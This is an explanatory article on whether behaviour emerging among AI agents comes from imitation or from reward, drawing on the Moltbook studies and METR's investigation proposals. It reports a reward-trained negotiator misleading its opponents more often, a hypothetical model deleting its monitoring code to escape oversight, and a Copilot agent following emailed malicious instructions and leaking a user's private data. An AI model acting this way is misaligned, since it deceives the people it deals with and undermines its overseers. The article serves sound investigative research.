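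Five other models without this training already scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than their opponent. Qwen3-8B could therefore probably mislead opponents before the training, and the reward made it do so more often. A second judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order, although its scores differed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran the bargaining without messages. The trained buyer's price advantage almost vanished, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept demanding high prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The study compared the model only before and after training, so it cannot show when honesty fell. It also had no random-reward control, so it cannot show how much further training would have lowered honesty whatever the reward.

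Training can also affect how often agents lie differently from how well they lie. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning on answers selected for honesty made incentive-driven lies less common, but selecting answers that favoured the company did not clearly make them more common. Selecting for deception made lies more successful in a control setting without clearly affecting how often the model lied under an incentive. Experimenters should record both the frequency and the success of lies at every checkpoint.

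Agents can also change while their weights stay fixed. *PROVE* (2026) describes agents that learn to accept claims without evidence because the game usually rewards them for it. They learn this through private reflections on earlier episodes, which are added to later prompts. Each checkpoint should therefore be tested with an empty memory, and again after a fixed number of episodes. Otherwise, a habit picked up during the test could be mistaken for an effect of training.

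### Branching one checkpoint

The decisive experiment starts several training runs from one checkpoint and gives them different rewards. In the example of the programming agents, suppose that 30% of groups use central assignment at the chosen checkpoint. The experimenter makes 20 copies of the model and trains five with each of these rewards, using a new random seed every time:

- The group loses points for duplicated work.
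- The group loses points whenever one agent assigns work to another.
- The group receives random points.
- The group earns points for solving unrelated mathematics problems.

The experimenter saves checkpoints at the same steps in every run and tests them with a prompt that doesn't mention points. In an invented example, central assignment rises from 30% to 70% when duplication is penalised, but ends at 5% when assignments are penalised, 35% with random rewards and 32% after training on mathematics. The duplication penalty then accounts for about 35 of the 40 percentage points of growth, and training of any kind for the other five. If each run counts as one observation, the probability that all five runs with the duplication penalty would end above all five with the assignment penalty by chance is 1 in 252.

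The trait needs to start at a rate that training can either raise or lower. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded copies of a model for reasoning according to three moral theories. Training shifted the model towards utilitarian and duty-based reasoning but had little effect on virtue ethics, apparently because the model already leaned towards it. An experimenter can also set the starting rate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to produce a chosen quotation 20% of the time, to study the effect of the starting rate separately from that of the reward.

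A partial version of the branching experiment already exists. The OLMo-3 developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the purely pretrained model in separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Running InstrumentalEval on these models would take little compute and would show whether scores depend on what each model was rewarded for. But none of the rewards favoured power-seeking, so a further run would have to include tasks that reward gaining resources or staying switched on.

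Branching shows that a reward changed how common a trait is, but the reward may still be selecting from behaviour that the model learned from text. To test this, the experimenter can repeat the branches from a matched model trained without accounts of managed teams and from earlier checkpoints, much as Lenski's group restarted its bacteria from frozen samples. If the penalty for duplicated work produces central assignment from every starting point, the model did not need those accounts to learn it. If the penalty does so only in models trained on those accounts, the models learned the behaviour from text and the reward made it common.

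## Judging behaviour seen in deployed agents

An outsider who sees surprising behaviour on a public forum cannot restart the agents from an earlier checkpoint or give them different rewards. The outsider usually doesn't know which models are running, what the agents' owners told them to do, or whether a person wrote a particular post. There is also only one run of the forum to study, with no control group to compare it against.

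Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the best-studied case. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Each agent gets private instructions from its owner and other instructions from the platform. It checks the forum on a schedule, typically every four hours or more.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name, but the researchers had no record of the agents' models or prompts. Similar posts could therefore come from one owner running many agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, so the accounts are far from independent observations.

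Reddit is not a proper control group for Moltbook either, because the two sites differ in age and size as well as in who posts. Goyal and colleagues found that 33.8% of Moltbook users who posted in the five communities studied did so in more than one, compared with 0.5% on Reddit. But those communities made up a much larger part of Moltbook than of Reddit, so some of the gap would exist regardless of who was posting.

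Rare behaviour is easy to find in a large volume of messages. De Marzo and colleagues had collected about 23.8 million posts and comments by October 2026. A kind of message that agents write once per million messages would appear about 24 times in that collection, which is enough for a news story. Researchers also cannot rerun the launch to see whether the agents would found a religion again.

### Posts that people wrote or steered

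Observers have to check for human involvement before they ask whether a behaviour came from imitation or incentives. On Moltbook, an owner could tell an agent what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

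Li's own test, based on posting rhythm, uses the coefficient of variation,

CV = s / m

where m is the average gap between an agent's posts and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at completely random times scores about 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

The test can be wrong in both directions. A person can write a script that posts every four hours, which would look autonomous. Conversely, if 19 of a regular agent's 20 gaps last four hours and the other lasts 68 hours because the site was down, the score is about 1.9, so the calculation has to leave outages out. (Moltbook did go down, from 31 January to 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.)

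Li used the shutdown to check the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-steered agents came back first. However, the platform had reset every agent's credentials, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention. Li also reports that agents with regular timing rose from 9.2% of active agents just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, but explains this by autonomous agents coming back first, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

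Li also argues from topics that faded after the restart. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li takes as a sign that people had been driving them. But all six viral topics declined, including the phrase "my human", which fell from 17.2% to 4.4%. Li traces that phrase to the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Fading novelty could explain part of every decline.

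Coordinated scripts are easier to detect. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This is strong evidence of coordination, though not of a single operator, because the accounts' comments were more varied than usual. To validate the rhythm test, researchers would need to run their own agents on such a forum and steer only some of them.

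### Sorting the Moltbook findings

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the forum's first 3.5 days, when 6,159 agents posted or commented. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The table sorts the main findings from these and the other studies.

| Finding on Moltbook | Comparison | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity per agent follows a power law with exponent 1.70 | Many kinds of network have similar heavy tails | Generic network effect |
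| Reply links connect agents in 2.91 steps on average | About 2.85 in a random network of the same size | Generic network effect |
| Agents discussing consciousness relate concepts to one another much as people do | Reddit's consciousness community | Likely imitation |
| Agents complain about spam, even where there is none | No matching human figure | Likely imitation |
| Token-trading messages make up 57.2% of posts | No matching human figure | Response to incentive, probably the owners' |
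| Popular agents post more after their most upvoted post | 50% of posts would follow a randomly chosen one | Undetermined |
| 5.83% of posts fit the agent's declared persona | 5% with randomly assigned personas | Undetermined |
| 19.7% of reply links go both ways | 30–70% on some human networks | Undetermined |
| Upvotes grow as discussion size to the power 0.79 | About 1 on Reddit | Undetermined |
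| The top 1% of authors write 47.7% of the content | 13.5% on Reddit | Undetermined |

An exponent of 1.70 means that agents with ten times as much activity are about 50 times rarer. Holtz warns that neither this pattern nor short paths between agents show that agents are socialising. The network had 5,981 agents, each linked to about 21 others on average. In a comparable random network, the average path is roughly ln(5,981)/ln(21.1), or 2.85 steps, which is almost exactly what Holtz measured. An agent's contacts were also linked to one another far more often than in a random network, but a few accounts that reply to nearly everyone could produce that too.

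Simple behaviour can produce a heavy tail in the number of writers per page. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a small public wiki where AI agents left messages for one another in June 2026. Their simulated agents started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a page at random from the last 100 edits. The chance that a page attracted at least ten writers was 8.4% in the simulation and 9.7% on the wiki. Like the rule-followers in the naming game, the simulated agents had no goals and no human text to imitate.

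Copying from the page is different from imitation, because the source is what other agents have just written rather than the training text. For pairs of competing forms, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed", De Marzo and colleagues estimated how much each agent copied and how much it brought with it. The probability of writing form A was

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page, μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when it shows only A. The sum μ_A + μ_B measures the agents' own habits. It averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for capitals, number formats and similar habits. Only the part that agents bring with them needs an explanation from training. The estimate is approximate because nobody logged what each agent read, and agents that wrote on the same page often had the same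 task, which could also make their wording alike.

The consciousness community is the clearest candidate for imitation, because nothing in the forum's rules rewards agents for relating concepts as human writers do. But words for negative emotions made up only 1.0% of agents' posts in the five communities, compared with 2.9% of people's posts on Reddit, and the overall difference in language was largest in a community for emotional confessions. Training the models to be polite assistants may have suppressed what they had learned from angrier human writing.

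The complaints about spam concerned automated messages for trading the forum's own tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing these messages in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of those posts were complaints. Sixty communities discussed the messages without having received any, and half of those communities had complaints. The complaints are likely imitation, because complaining doesn't remove spam and human forums are full of such protests. But the agents may have seen the messages elsewhere on the site, and people may have written some of the complaints.

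The token messages look like a response to incentives. On 9 February, agents posted 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Any profit would go to the owners, so the surge probably reflects people's decisions rather than a strategy the agents found for themselves.

The evidence that agents respond to upvotes is weaker than it first appears. Feng and colleagues measured what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and about 35% for moderately popular agents, below the 50% expected by chance. Agents that became popular early and stayed active longer would produce the same pattern.

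Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better baseline, shuffled votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten, and tested whether the content of the next block moved towards the best-rated posts and away from the worst-rated. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled. The real and shuffled votes gave almost the same result, centred on zero. Upvotes might still change how often agents post without changing what they post about.

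Feng and colleagues report that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their declared personas after their most upvoted post. However, the flood of token messages, which arrived about two weeks after launch, could have lowered the similarity of later posts regardless of votes. It could also explain part of the weak fit to personas overall. Moreover, the personas are public descriptions, which may differ from the private instructions an agent follows. Nobody made the same measurement on people, whose posts may not match their profiles closely either.

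Estimates of reciprocity vary with the definition and the period. Li found 1.1% and Feng and colleagues found 2.9%, both over longer periods than Holtz studied. All are low by human standards, which counts against the idea that agents closely copy human conversation. But random links in Holtz's network would go both ways only 0.2% of the time, so agents returned to the same partners more often than chance. The forum's design could account for much of the difference between agents and people, because an agent that wakes every few hours and answers the newest posts will seldom meet the same partner twice.

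The upvote pattern is the most robust difference between Moltbook and Reddit. A discussion ten times as large attracts about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook and about ten times as many on Reddit. In their Moltbook study, De Marzo and colleagues ruled out downvotes, early saturation of votes, the author's standing and contentious content as causes, but did not find the cause. An obvious possible cause of the concentration of activity is that software can post with almost no effort. The busiest agent in the five communities wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, while the busiest Reddit user wrote 216. But the data do not show whether the agents' models, their owners' settings or spam scripts were responsible.

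### What a root-cause investigation needs

The reason for an action affects what a developer should do about it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them may be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it would try to get round the filter.

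In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately organised themselves on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The outside investigators' scope excluded earlier incidents in training, so the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose there. The same month, METR published proposals for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents.

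According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR believes investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. If the behaviour recurs with no person taking part, human steering was not necessary. Investigators can also test whether it persists without a particular payoff, in which case that payoff was not necessary, or without the other agents' messages. If an agent does the same thing alone, it is not a population-level effect. However, rerunning a finished model cannot separate the influence of human text from that of training reward, because both have already shaped its weights.

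METR also wants investigators to use automated classifiers to find out how often similar episodes occurred in the training data. If none was rewarded during reinforcement learning, direct reward is an unlikely cause of the behaviour, though reward for something related could still have produced it. Finding no similar accounts in the pretraining text could likewise make direct imitation unlikely, though a classifier can miss accounts in unfamiliar wording. A match is much weaker evidence for imitation, because a model can be trained on accounts of a behaviour without acquiring it.

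For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablations, which can test whether those matches mattered. If the behaviour still appears after retraining without the matching text, or without the rewarded episodes, that material was not necessary for it.

Investigators also need complete transcripts and interviews with staff, which can reveal a planted instruction or a disposition that developers deliberately trained into the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which researchers emailed malicious instructions to a user of Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, and the agent then revealed the user's private information. Anyone who had only a record of the agent's actions might have thought it acted on its own initiative.

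### A checklist for new reports of emergent behaviour

Readers can use these steps, in order, to assess a new claim that agents have spontaneously developed a behaviour. The early steps require only public information.

1. Restate the claim as a specific trait. "Forty agents repeated the same three phrases" is testable, while "the agents founded a religion" is not.
2. Find the original posts or logs. A screenshot may be fake or leave out the prompt.
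3. Find out how many agents and messages the researchers or journalists searched to find the example.
4. Ask who else could have written the messages, including owners, outsiders with access and people running scripts.
5. Read the prompt, the platform's instructions and whatever the agents could see just before they acted. If the behaviour appears there, it needs no deeper explanation.
6. Compare the pattern with a simulation of simple rules, such as copying a recent message at random.
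7. Count the independent cases. A thousand accounts may belong to one owner, and several models may share a training lineage.
8. Check whether the same model behaves this way when it is alone. If it does, the group did not create the behaviour.
9. Work out who gains from the behaviour, and whether it changes when the gain does. A claim that agents respond to rewards needs a baseline with the rewards shuffled.
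10. Look for human details that earn the agents nothing. They are better evidence of imitation than anything useful.
11. Ask whether the developer has rerun the models, searched the training data or carried out ablations. Until someone has, treat any verdict of imitation or incentives as provisional.
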